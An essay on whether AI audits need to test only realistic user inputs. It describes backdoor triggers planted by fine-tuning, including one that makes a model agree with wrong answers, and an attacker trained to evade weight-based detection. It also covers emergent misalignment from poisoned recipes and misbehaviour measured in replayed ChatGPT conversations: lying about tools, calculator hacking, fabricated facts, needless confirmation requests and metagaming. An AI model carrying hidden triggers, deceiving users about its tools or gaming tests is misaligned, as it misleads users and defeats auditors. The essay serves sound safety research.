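# Do audits of AI models need to cover only the inputs users will send?

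## The question: which inputs must an audit cover?

An audit of an AI model is a structured test that the model's developer or an outsider runs to support a claim about how the model will behave in use. The auditor sends the model some inputs (the audit sample), reads the outputs, and infers how the model will respond to inputs that nobody has tried. Auditors of language models have to make this inference because there are too many possible inputs to test. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than six billion billion different four-token messages. Auditors disagree about how to choose which inputs to test. Some would test only the kinds of input that users will send. Others would also look for failures on inputs that users send very rarely or, as far as anyone knows, never.

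The disagreement matters most for fine-tuned models, which someone has trained further on new examples. Third parties often fine-tune published models, and the extra training can give a model a behaviour that appears only on a narrow set of inputs.

### A model with a hidden phrase

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a small example in which a language model is fine-tuned to answer questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model still answers Lima. Suppose a fraction of the training examples are altered so that the phrase "Quartz ledger:" precedes the question and the target answer agrees with the user's suggestion. The finished model still answers Lima to the same user, unless the message opens with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it answers Quito.

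The phrase is a trigger, meaning an input, or a feature of inputs, on which a model behaves in a way it otherwise does not. The agreement with wrong suggestions is a dormant behaviour because it appears only on the trigger and leaves all other outputs unchanged. If someone planted the trigger and the behaviour, the two together are usually called a backdoor.

Suppose the tampered version of this model is about to replace the honest version already in service, and the two give identical answers to every message without the phrase "Quartz ledger:". An auditor asks both versions the same ten thousand questions and compares the answers. If none of the questions contains the phrase, the answers will all match, so even better graders could not detect the tampering.

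Real backdoors usually also change a model's outputs on inputs without the trigger, though an attacker can reduce these changes. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared backdoored models with the original model and found that an ordinary backdoor alters the output probabilities even on unrelated text. When they penalised the model during training for drifting from the original on trigger-free inputs, the hidden behaviour ranked far lower in the list of differences. Standard benchmarks can miss even an ordinary backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026) tested backdoors that make AI agents issue hidden tool calls, and a poisoned model scored within 0.3 points of a clean fine-tune on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy.

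A trigger can also be an ordinary topic. Petrowitsch and colleagues built models whose trigger was any question about classical music, or any mention of Elon Musk. Triggers can also arise without anyone planting them on purpose. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which a fifth were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers (roughly, harmful or hostile ones) to a standard set of general questions. But when told that the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time. The researchers chose the poisoned recipes, but the resulting misalignment extended well beyond recipes, to a remark that any user might make.

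### Access, and where the inputs come from

How an auditor can deal with a trigger depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the activations (the intermediate values that the model computes on a given input) and the gradients (how a result would shift if those numbers changed), and may also be able to fine-tune the model further. In the running example, the two versions have the same outputs but different weights. Khilar's method compares the suspect's weights with those of the original model and a few clean fine-tunes, and ranks "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens without running the suspect. The method fails against an attacker, also built by Khilar, who trains the model against the statistic used for this ranking.

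The answer also depends on where the inputs come from. The deployment distribution gives the probability of each input the model might receive once it is in use. The trigger rate is the share of inputs that contain the trigger, written ε for the source the auditor samples from and δ for deployment. These depend on who sends the inputs as well as on the model. "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, so about one in six billion billion messages made of random tokens would start with it, but somebody at an accounting firm with a client called Quartz might type it every morning.

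### How many queries it takes to find a trigger

Suppose an auditor with black-box access draws inputs independently and at random from a source with trigger rate ε. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works through what follows, and the mathematics is elementary. Each query misses the trigger with probability 1 − ε, so m queries all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m. The number of queries up to the first hit, N, then has a geometric distribution, whose mean is

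E[N] = 1/ε.

An auditor who wants to have hit the trigger with probability at least 1 − η needs (1 − ε)^m to be no larger than η. Because 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), it is enough that e^(−εm) ≤ η, which rearranges to

m ≥ ln(1/η)/ε.

For ε = 0.001 and 95% confidence (η = 0.05), ln 20 is about 2.996, so the auditor needs 2,996 queries. (Solving without the approximation gives 2,995.) The average of 1,000 is a poor guide to how many queries to plan, because an auditor who stops after 1,000 misses the trigger 37% of the time.

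Nothing in the formula softens as triggers get rarer. Divide ε by a thousand and the bill goes up a thousandfold.

| Trigger rate ε | Average queries to first hit | Queries for 95% | Queries for 99% | Time for 95% at one query a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,996 | 4,606 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 2,995,733 | 4,605,171 | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | about 3.0 billion | about 4.6 billion | 95 years |

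Running queries in parallel shortens the wait but leaves the cost where it was.

These figures also assume that the model fails whenever the trigger is present, which is close to true for Khilar's models and false for the fishing trip. An input's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour when the model answers once. If that probability is p for every triggered input, the chance of seeing the failure on each query is pε. When p is 8.7%, exposing a trigger present in one message per thousand with 95% confidence takes about 34,400 queries, more than eleven times the figure in the table.

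Choosing each query based on the last answer helps an auditor only if the answers reveal something about the triggers. In the running example they do not, and Srivastava proves that when the triggers are scattered over the inputs without any pattern, m queries, however they are chosen, have at most an mε chance of hitting one. This is a worst case by construction, and Srivastava states explicitly that the bounds do not show that typical trained models are like this. An auditor who guesses that fish recipes might be connected to fishing trips has a much shorter search.

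### The reply from real use, and what it assumes

One reply is that even if the arithmetic is right, an audit can ignore inputs the model won't receive in use. On this view, which I'll call the deployment-distribution reply, a trigger too rare for the auditor to find is also too rare for users to encounter, so a good sample of real use is enough. Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms professionally, takes a similar position in her blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (mathbabe, 2024). She uses all the historical data she can get to see how a system treated actual people, and she thinks an auditor should decide whether something is going wrong and leave the question of why to whoever has to fix it. Her example, a system that treats black patients badly, is quite different from a chatbot with a secret phrase, but the same reasoning applies.

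Srivastava's own definitions make the reply most precise. Harm is a loss between 0 and 1, with an average of ℓ₀ on ordinary inputs and ℓ₁ on triggered ones. If a fraction δ of inputs in deployment are triggered, the average loss is δℓ₁ + (1 − δ)ℓ₀, which is δ(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀) more than the loss of the model before tampering. If the auditor samples from real use, δ equals ε, the trigger rate in the audit. A trigger rate of one in a million then adds at most a millionth to the average loss, so an auditor who doesn't run three million queries risks missing only that small increase.

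That conclusion needs four premises.

1. Only behaviour in use matters. The formula averages over inputs that arrive, and a flaw that no input ever reaches counts for nothing in it. Someone who wants an audit to reveal tampering as such will object here. The arguments on each side are in "The case for testing only on realistic inputs" and "The case for looking beyond the sample".

2. The sample matches use, so that δ really does equal ε. Srivastava's counterexample is a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner drives in snow on nearly every trip. "Replaying real conversations before release" looks at a serious attempt to build a matching sample, and "When the inputs change after the audit" at how the match breaks down.

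3. The sample is large enough for the harm at stake. Users send far more messages than auditors do. With a trigger in one message per 100,000, an auditor who tries 3,000 has a 97% chance of seeing nothing, while a service handling a million messages a day meets the trigger about ten times daily. Ten wrong capitals a day would trouble few people, but the same count of lethal instructions would be another matter. See "How many failures a clean audit leaves possible" and "When a few failures outweigh all the rest".

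4. Nobody steers inputs towards the trigger. Whoever planted "Quartz ledger:" knows the phrase and can type it at will, so for that person's messages δ is whatever they want it to be. Other people may go looking for it. This is the matter of "When users search for inputs that fail".

The reply holds only if all four conditions are met. A sample can match real use perfectly and still be too small. Even with a large, representative sample of last month's traffic, an auditor can learn little about how the model will respond to a phrase that someone posts online tomorrow.

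### Realistic inputs and black-box access are separate claims

The debate often conflates the claim that only realistic inputs matter with the claim that black-box access suffices. The first is about which behaviour an audit should cover, and the second is about what evidence an auditor needs in order to learn about that behaviour. The two can seem to go together because O'Neil defends both in answer to a single paper. That paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), argues that auditors should have more access and should find failures that typical test sets miss.

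An auditor who tests only realistic inputs may still want more than black-box access. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. To judge whether a reply was misaligned, such as whether the model had deceived the user about its tools, their graders also read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, which outsiders cannot see. It is unclear how much this extra access helps. In a version of the study that used public conversations, predicted rates of misaligned behaviour were off by a factor of 2.5 on average with the chain of thought and 3.1 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

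A simpler reason to combine the two is that a failure can occur well within realistic use and still be too rare to sample. Williams and colleagues describe a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a one in ten chance of including it. An auditor who cares only about real use might still read the weights if finding the failure that way took fewer resources.

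The opposite combination is just as coherent, and it is common. Red-teamers, who test a model with deliberately hostile or strange inputs, often work through the same interface as customers. They may accept judging the model by its outputs but still insist on testing unlikely inputs, such as those that begin with "Quartz ledger:". OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the replayed conversations as a complement to red-teaming, not a replacement for it.

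Evidence about one claim therefore does not settle the other. Khilar's method reads "ledger" out of the weights, which shows that weights can hold information that ordinary outputs do not. That result leaves open whether an auditor needed to know about a phrase that no customer types.

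## The case for testing only on realistic inputs

The deployment-distribution reply depends on the behaviourist position that an audit needs to establish only what a model does on the inputs it receives. Some people who hold a version of this position are professional algorithm auditors. Others developed methods for testing ordinary software by sampling from its expected use, decades before there were language models to test.

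### O'Neil's five answers

O'Neil's post on mathbabe responds to five limitations that Casper and colleagues see in black-box audits. She read their paper hoping to learn what more she could do with better access, but she thought all five points were wrong.

One complaint about black-box auditors is that they cannot anticipate the strange inputs that lead to strange behaviour, so they choose what to test by rules of thumb. O'Neil replies that she doesn't need to choose, because she uses historical records and adds no synthetic cases. Companies provide these records voluntarily or because a regulator insists. The records include strange inputs roughly as often as such inputs occur in practice. She also rejects the aim of understanding the system, which she calls unattainable because even the people who wrote the code don't really understand it.

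O'Neil accepts two of the complaints about black-box access: it doesn't let an auditor study a system's components separately, and it gives little help with repairs. She thinks neither matters, because both jobs belong to engineers. An auditor who also sold repairs would have a reason to find problems, or to find only the fixable ones. This argument applies to language models without changes.

Casper and colleagues also warn that methods for explaining a model from the outside are unreliable, and that a system can pass statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning is flawed. O'Neil agrees about explanations of algorithms, which she thinks are almost always nonsense. But she doesn't mind flawed reasoning as long as the system consistently passes a battery of tests instead of just one.

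A commenter named Gerald worried that this amounted to ticking a box, and that the underlying flaw could cause something worse later. An anonymous respondent agreed but said that every audit has this problem. The respondent argued that systems change in weird ways, so somebody has to keep monitoring them, and that checking that the box stays ticked is "kind of all you can do".

A lot depends on the word "consistently". The tampered model in the running example passes every test that leaves out "Quartz ledger:", and it could keep passing for years at a company where nobody types the phrase. By O'Neil's standard, nothing is wrong with the model until somebody types it. Monitoring might catch the failure, but only after it has happened.

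### From decision algorithms to language models

O'Neil writes about algorithms that make decisions about people and leave some groups worse off. These harms are frequent and easy to count. Suppose a hospital's algorithm offers extra care to 50% of white patients and 40% of equally sick black patients. With 1,000 records from each group, chance alone would typically move the difference between the two rates by about 2.2 percentage points. The gap is 10 points, more than four times that, so an auditor would be very unlikely to miss it, and reading the algorithm's code would add little.

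A hidden phrase that appears in none of the records leaves no such gap.

An unreleased language model also has no records like O'Neil's, which show what the audited system did to actual people. Its auditor has to use inputs from users of an earlier model, as OpenAI did. Somebody then has to decide which of the new model's answers are harmful, which is harder with a page of prose than with a yes or no on a loan.

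Some failures of language models resemble O'Neil's cases. If a chatbot gave worse medical advice to people who write in a regional dialect, a few thousand real conversations would probably show it. Her method suits any failure that is common within a group the auditor thought to compare, but it is much less useful for finding a failure that almost nobody has encountered yet.

### The least access an audit needs

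Companies are reluctant to open their systems to outsiders, who might leak trade secrets or find something embarrassing. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues therefore ask in *Auditing AI* how little access an auditor needs. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model and the trained model. Only the trained model determines how the system behaves. The same training data can produce a hiring system that discriminates or one that doesn't, depending on how the developer uses the data.

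They conclude that black-box access to the trained model is in many cases more than enough, and compare auditing this way to crash-testing a car without inspecting every part.

The comparison with crash tests is a good argument for black-box access but a poor one for testing only on realistic inputs. Nearly all car journeys end without a crash, but testers deliberately study crashes because they kill people. Cen and colleagues likewise let the auditor choose any inputs, and they mention testing how well a model performs on an outlier population. An auditor who follows their advice could spend the whole budget on inputs that few users will ever send.

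They also suggest that capping the number of queries might be appropriate, since someone with unlimited queries could in theory reconstruct the model. A cap would restrict what sampling can find. With 10,000 queries, an auditor has a 95% chance of hitting a trigger only if it occurs at least once in about 3,300 inputs. Cen and colleagues also see testing outputs as limited because a person contesting a decision may want to know how the system reached it.

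### Testing software in proportion to its use

Testers of ordinary software also have far more possible inputs than they can try. John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories recommended starting from an operational profile, a numerical description of how people will use the system. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, Musa (1993) proposed dividing development effort among a system's functions according to use. Slides by Musa (1999) describe a telephone system in which answered voice calls without a pager make up 18% of operations, unanswered ones 17%, and fax calls 15%. If testers split their effort in these proportions and a deadline stops them early, the most used functions will already have had the most testing.

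Statistical usage testing uses the profile to sample test cases. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, describe a tester who draws test cases at random from all possible uses, in proportion to expected use, without needing to know how the program works. They contrast this with coverage testing, in which a tester who knows the code designs tests to exercise every path through it. They object that coverage testing is as likely to find a rare failure as a frequent one.

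Cobb and Mills take their evidence from IBM. In a 1984 study, Ed Adams examined every failure report over several years for nine of the company's most widely used software products and traced each failure to its cause. Cobb and Mills group the faults by how long a single user would run the software, on average, before encountering each one.

| Average use before one user meets the fault | Share of faults | Share of failures a typical user sees |
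|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The two rarest groups contain 61.6% of the faults but cause 2.9% of the failures, while the two most frequent contain 1.4% of the faults and cause 53.7% of the failures. The pattern hardly varies between products. In each of the nine, the rarest group contains between 31.2% and 34.3% of the faults.

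Cobb and Mills calculate from these figures that usage testing is 21 times as effective as coverage testing at lengthening the average time between failures. Usage testers are more likely to find the faults that cause frequent failures, and removing those faults prevents more failures. Adams also found that most failures were caused by someone's attempt to fix a different failure, so fixing a fault that causes a failure only about once in 5,000 years may leave users worse off.

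This is the best empirical support for the behaviourist position, but it has some gaps. Cobb and Mills were promoting usage testing, and the factor of 21 comes from a calculation that assumes coverage testers find every fault with equal ease, not from an experiment comparing teams of testers. Adams's data also leave out faults that no customer had yet met and reported, and disputes about hidden triggers concern faults of this kind. The table doesn't weight failures by severity, so a misprinted page counts as much as a lost database.

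Musa did weigh failures by the damage they cause. Course slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology credit him with a scale that ties the acceptable failure rate to that damage. A failure costing $1 may happen once an hour, one costing $1,000 once every six weeks or so, and one that kills hundreds of people and costs over a billion dollars once in 114,000 years. At each level, cost multiplied by rate comes to about a dollar an hour, so the scale works by average loss, just as Srivastava's formula does. No testing team could check the target for the most severe failures by sampling, because the team would have to run the software for more than 114,000 years.

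Usage testing was also only half of the method that Cobb and Mills recommended, which they called Cleanroom engineering. The method prioritized preventing defects over removing them, according to *Cleanroom software engineering*. Developers proved mathematically that each piece of code met its specification, without running or even compiling it. A separate team then certified the result by testing it on a sample of expected uses. Cobb and Mills thought the statistics would remain valid with about five fixes per thousand lines of code, but ordinary development needed 20 to 60. In one research project, the certifiers ran 989 test cases, found 36 failures and certified a reliability of 0.9978, or roughly one failure in 450 uses.

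Auditors of language models can copy the sampling but not the proofs, since nobody can write a specification for a chatbot and prove that the weights meet it. Someone also has to build the profile, a model of expected use that, according to the National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999), can help people decide whether to keep testing or deploy. This is harder for a chatbot because, unlike a telephone system, it has no list of operations. Musa suggests using the profile to reduce the number of little-used operations, but a chatbot's developer can't remove the rare requests.

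### Why auditors and users should meet a trigger equally often

Usage testing works because the faults that testers miss are mostly ones that users seldom encounter. The deployment-distribution reply extends this reasoning to behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger activates it. If the trigger was created without regard to who would send inputs, users and auditors should encounter it at the same rate per input.

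Srivastava proves a version of this claim in Lemma 3.6 of the paper on black-box limits. Give every possible input x a random number h(x), uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and call x a trigger if h(x) is less than ε. Any particular input then has probability ε of being a trigger. Now let D be any distribution over inputs, such as the auditor's test set or a year of real traffic. The expected share of triggers in D, averaged over the random assignment, is

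E_h[P_{x∼D}(h(x) < ε)] = E_{x∼D}[P_h(h(x) < ε)] = E_{x∼D}[ε] = ε.

The first step swaps the order of the two averages, which Fubini's theorem permits. After the swap, the inner probability is ε for every x, whatever D is, so its average over x is also ε. Srivastava concludes in Remark 3.7 that under this construction the expected trigger rate in deployment, δ, cannot be far above ε.

In one way this is better than the reply requires, because the auditor's sample doesn't have to resemble real use. An auditor who tests only on sonnets encounters triggers at the same expected rate as users who ask only about tax.

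The lemma is about an average over many random assignments, though, and a deployed model has just one set of triggers. Suppose ε is one in a thousand and users only send ten different messages, all equally often. In about 99% of assignments, none of the ten is a trigger and δ is zero. In the other 1%, at least one is a trigger and δ is 10% or more. The average δ is still one in a thousand, but users in that 1% of assignments would face a δ at least 100 times as high. If users instead send millions of different messages and no single message is common, δ will be close to ε in nearly every assignment.

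A more serious limitation is that real triggers are rarely scattered at random. Every input containing the phrase "Quartz ledger:" is a trigger, and one accounting firm may send most of them. Triggered inputs also share a feature in Srivastava's case of snowy roads and in the experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, where the feature is a fishing trip. When triggered inputs share a feature, they can come mostly from one group of users, and the lemma no longer applies.

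Where it does apply, the auditor's ignorance is cheap. An auditor who never finds a trigger misses only the increase δ(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀) described earlier, which now averages εL, where L is short for ℓ₁ − ℓ₀. Srivastava also proves that no auditor can do very much better in the worst case. With m queries, chosen in any way, the expected error is at least

(εL/4)(1 − mε).

For a trigger rate of one in a million, 3,000 queries and L at its maximum of 1, that comes to about one part in four million, a quarter of the average error from ignoring triggers.

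It also makes no difference whether ε comes from one trigger or many. *Modeling the Incidence of Postrelease Errors in Software* argues that errors which are individually improbable can together cause failures at a significant rate. But a sample is likely to miss all of the triggers only if their combined rate is low. A thousand separate triggers, each present in a different one-millionth of inputs, have a combined rate of one in a thousand, so 3,000 queries would very probably hit at least one of them.

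The equal-rarity argument is about failure rates. Even at the same rate, users will meet more failures than auditors do if they send far more inputs. In Adams's data, one of the rarest faults would affect a given customer once every 5,000 years on average, so with 5,000 customers it would affect one of them about once a year. The argument can reassure an individual user, but a company responsible for all its users also needs to know the total number of failures.

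### "Likely to encounter" in the alignment debate

Nobody seems to have argued in print, without qualification, that audits of frontier language models (the most capable ones) need to cover only the inputs users will send, though some people may well hold that view. The closest statement comes from a debate about whether future AIs will scheme, meaning pretend to share human goals while planning to gain power. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) dispute the argument that training will probably produce schemers because more possible goals lead to scheming than to honest behaviour.

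Part of Belrose and Pope's case concerns what it means for a system to have the right goal. They borrow an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, but most small black dots where it lives are flies, so a frog that aimed at black dots would eat just as well. Fodor thought this was a problem for the theory of natural selection, because selection cannot favour one aim over the other. Belrose and Pope think there is no further fact about what the frog is really aiming at. They write that training only has to produce systems that "behave the right way in all scenarios they are likely to encounter". In their view, such systems have the right aims in every sense that matters in practice.

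This is a claim about goals, and Belrose and Pope don't turn it into advice for auditors, but some of their evidence is relevant to audits. They describe a network trained on 992 of the 100 million four-digit addition problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers gets most other sums wrong, yet networks trained in the usual way learn to add. They also argue that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little. That bias would make a sudden switch in behaviour on some obscure cue less likely. If they are right, good behaviour on a realistic sample is evidence of good behaviour on many inputs outside it.

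That evidence is about ordinary training. Belrose and Pope also cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues explicitly rewarded networks for doing badly on data held back from training. The networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. It is therefore possible to deliberately make a model that behaves well on the sample and badly elsewhere, as Khilar did with "Quartz ledger:". So a clean sample is better evidence against accidents than against sabotage. It isn't conclusive even for accidents, because a model trained on poisoned fish recipes turned hostile on inputs about fishing trips, which the researchers had never trained it to do.

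Matthew Barnett, replying to Belrose and Pope on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, agreed that the counting argument was weak but thought it was too early for sweeping claims about how future systems will behave or work inside. Joe Carlsmith, whose report their essay criticises, also replied there. He welcomed the challenge but objected that the essay had left out two of his arguments, both of which depend on the path that training takes.

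The phrase "likely to encounter" is ambiguous, since it could mean likely during training or likely in use. A model that does well on the inputs it was trained on can fail on the ones it meets in use, just as a frog that feeds by snapping at black dots does well until someone moves it to a pond where the dots are lead shot. An auditor who relies on the phrase has to mean inputs that are likely in use, but usually has data only from training.

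In a footnote, Belrose and Pope use a stricter test. They argue that a change in a system's goals must change its behaviour in some possible scenario, and that a change with no such effect would have no practical consequences. A message that opens with "Quartz ledger:" is clearly possible, even if unlikely, so the honest and tampered models differ in a way that could matter under this test. Under the main text's test, they differ only if somebody is likely to type the phrase.

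## Replaying real conversations before release

Williams and colleagues replayed real ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model, a method they call deployment simulation. They estimated how often the model would misbehave, then compared those estimates with its behaviour after release. This makes their study the most developed test so far of whether a sample of real use predicts how a model will behave in use.

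### How the replays work

The method has five steps.

1. The researchers pick user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the model in service. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. The candidate, meaning the model awaiting release, writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
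4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and freeze the instructions for the grader, a language model that labels each reply. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for that kind of misbehaviour.
5. After release, the same grader labels the model's replies to real users, and the researchers compare the two sets of rates.

Suppose a user has asked ChatGPT about the history of a local railway and then types "how many passengers a day was that?" The researchers cut the conversation there and let the candidate model answer. If it uses its browser tool to divide the yearly total by 365 but acts as though it looked the answer up, the grader should label the reply as calculator hacking, one of the listed kinds of misbehaviour.

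The candidate model writes only one reply per conversation, so the replays can miss problems that develop as a user reacts to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but the forecasts then predict only how often the grader will label a behavior, which may differ from how often it occurs. If a model deceived users in a way the grader couldn't detect, both the forecast and the rate measured after release would miss the deception, and the two would still agree. To detect some kinds of deception, the grader relies on the model's chain of thought, which may not stay readable in future models.

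### The conversations in the study

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all "Thinking" versions that reason before they answer. For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine concern honesty, such as misstating what a tool returned or claiming to have finished a task.

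Williams and colleagues excluded much of OpenAI's traffic, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (through which other companies use the models in their own products), Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), temporary chats, employees' chats and any conversation with a file attached. They also used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. If the accounting firm that types "Quartz ledger:" every morning has an Enterprise account, replaying more conversations from this source would still miss its messages.

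The analyses of the earlier models were retrospective, and only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. Williams and colleagues registered a set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, made the replay software more realistic after the model's release, and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the following day, so the researchers could not have fitted the new forecasts to the results.

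### What the forecasts got right and wrong

A developer deciding whether to release a model may first want to know which problems will get worse. Williams and colleagues compared the replays with a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI already used for its published safety reports. These prompts also come from real conversations, but OpenAI chose them because earlier models had misbehaved on them.

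The comparison covers nine categories of disallowed content across three launches, or 27 cases. In 13 of them, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays got the direction of the change right in 12 of those 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did in 7. Three of the six errors from the difficult prompts were in the extremism category, where all four models had a failure rate of zero on those prompts, so the results couldn't show which model was worse.

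In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the replays were right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times. Replaying real conversations therefore has an advantage only when changes are large. Those changes matter most, but a developer doesn't know in advance which changes will be large.

The replays also estimate how often a behaviour will occur, which a set of difficult prompts doesn't do directly. Across 60 pairs of category and launch, the forecast and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour with a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast at about 7 or 15.

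The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because even a crude forecast will correlate well with the outcome. Some categories are a hundred times as common as others, and they mostly stay that way from one model to the next. On the 20 rates published for GPT-5.4, the replays give a correlation of about 0.88, while assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 gives about 0.87.

This table shows some of the better and worse forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

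| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

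Lying about tools more than tripled, and the replays predicted the new rate almost exactly. An auditor who had assumed no change would have missed the increase. Calculator hacking also more than tripled, but the replays predicted that it would nearly disappear, and the real rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

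The researchers had predicted that the replays would beat an assumption of no change overall, but their average score was slightly worse, even though they did better in 11 of the 20 categories. The difference in average score was far from significant (p = 0.66). The score penalises a forecast according to how improbable it makes the observed counts, so common categories influence it most. Fabricated facts worsened the replays' average the most. Excluding that category would have given the replays the better average, though excluding lying about tools would have made their average much worse.

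The replays seemed to do better in an earlier version of the analysis, partly because of a copying error. The researchers had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look less accurate than it was. They found the mistake after seeing the outcomes, corrected it and published both versions. They also corrected an error in the estimates based on difficult prompts. The replays still beat those estimates in six of nine categories, with a p-value of 0.047, but the researchers say not to treat this result as confirmatory.

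The replays came closer to the actual rates than the no-change forecast did in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This is roughly what one would expect, since the error of a no-change forecast grows with the size of the change. GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories, so the no-change forecast was hard to improve on. A developer could reasonably start from the old rates and treat a large difference in the replays as a reason to investigate.

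### Looking for new kinds of misbehaviour

Anyone who assumes that a new model will behave like the previous one will miss kinds of misbehaviour that the previous one didn't have. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and it was the only significant new misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT over the whole period. Their automated audit detected it when they retrospectively ran the audit on replays for GPT-5.1. The original conversations didn't need to contain the behaviour, because the new model produced it in response to ordinary requests.

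This is only one success, on a relatively common behaviour that the researchers already knew about when they ran the audit. They call it limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is.

For GPT-5.4, the audit of about 700,000 real conversations after release found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers had calculated beforehand that such a result would make them 95% confident that no new kind occurred in more than about one in 35,000 conversations, provided that the audit detects every kind that appears at least ten times and that there are at most ten new kinds to find. The figure depends on the first condition, which is an assumption.

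### Where the errors came from

A replay can go wrong in two ways. The old conversations may differ from the ones the new model will receive, or the replay software may treat the model differently from the live service. The reply that audits need to cover only the inputs users will send depends on the first difference being small, so it matters which difference caused a replay's errors.

Williams and colleagues separated the effect of the replay software from the effect of the inputs. They first ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. These have the right inputs, so any difference from the real rates must come from the replay software. They then compared these results with GPT-5.4's replies to GPT-5.2's conversations. Both sets of replies were produced with the same software, so any difference between them must come from the inputs.

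Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the software. With a perfect replay environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies through a different system from the one that serves users, a problem they have since fixed.

This is good evidence that a sample can match real use, at least between consecutive models a few months apart. The conversations people had with GPT-5.2 were a decent but imperfect stand-in for the ones they would have with GPT-5.4, and the researchers warn that use can change much more than this. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in service than between one model and the next, though OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during that time. The researchers had drawn openings from a long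 period and now think that using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

The finding also shows that auditors need more than the right inputs. An auditor could copy every message correctly and still badly misjudge calculator hacking if the browser tool, or something else around the model, didn't work as it does in the live service.

### Models rarely mistake replays for tests

Replays also help with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, in which case the test measures only how it behaves in tests.

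Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched the original model's chain of thought for explicit statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for metagaming, meaning any reasoning about how others are overseeing or scoring it.

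| Measure | Real traffic | Replays | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector calls the transcript a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Model states that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The detector mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or instructions to save the answer in a file called solution.py. When it mistook real traffic for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

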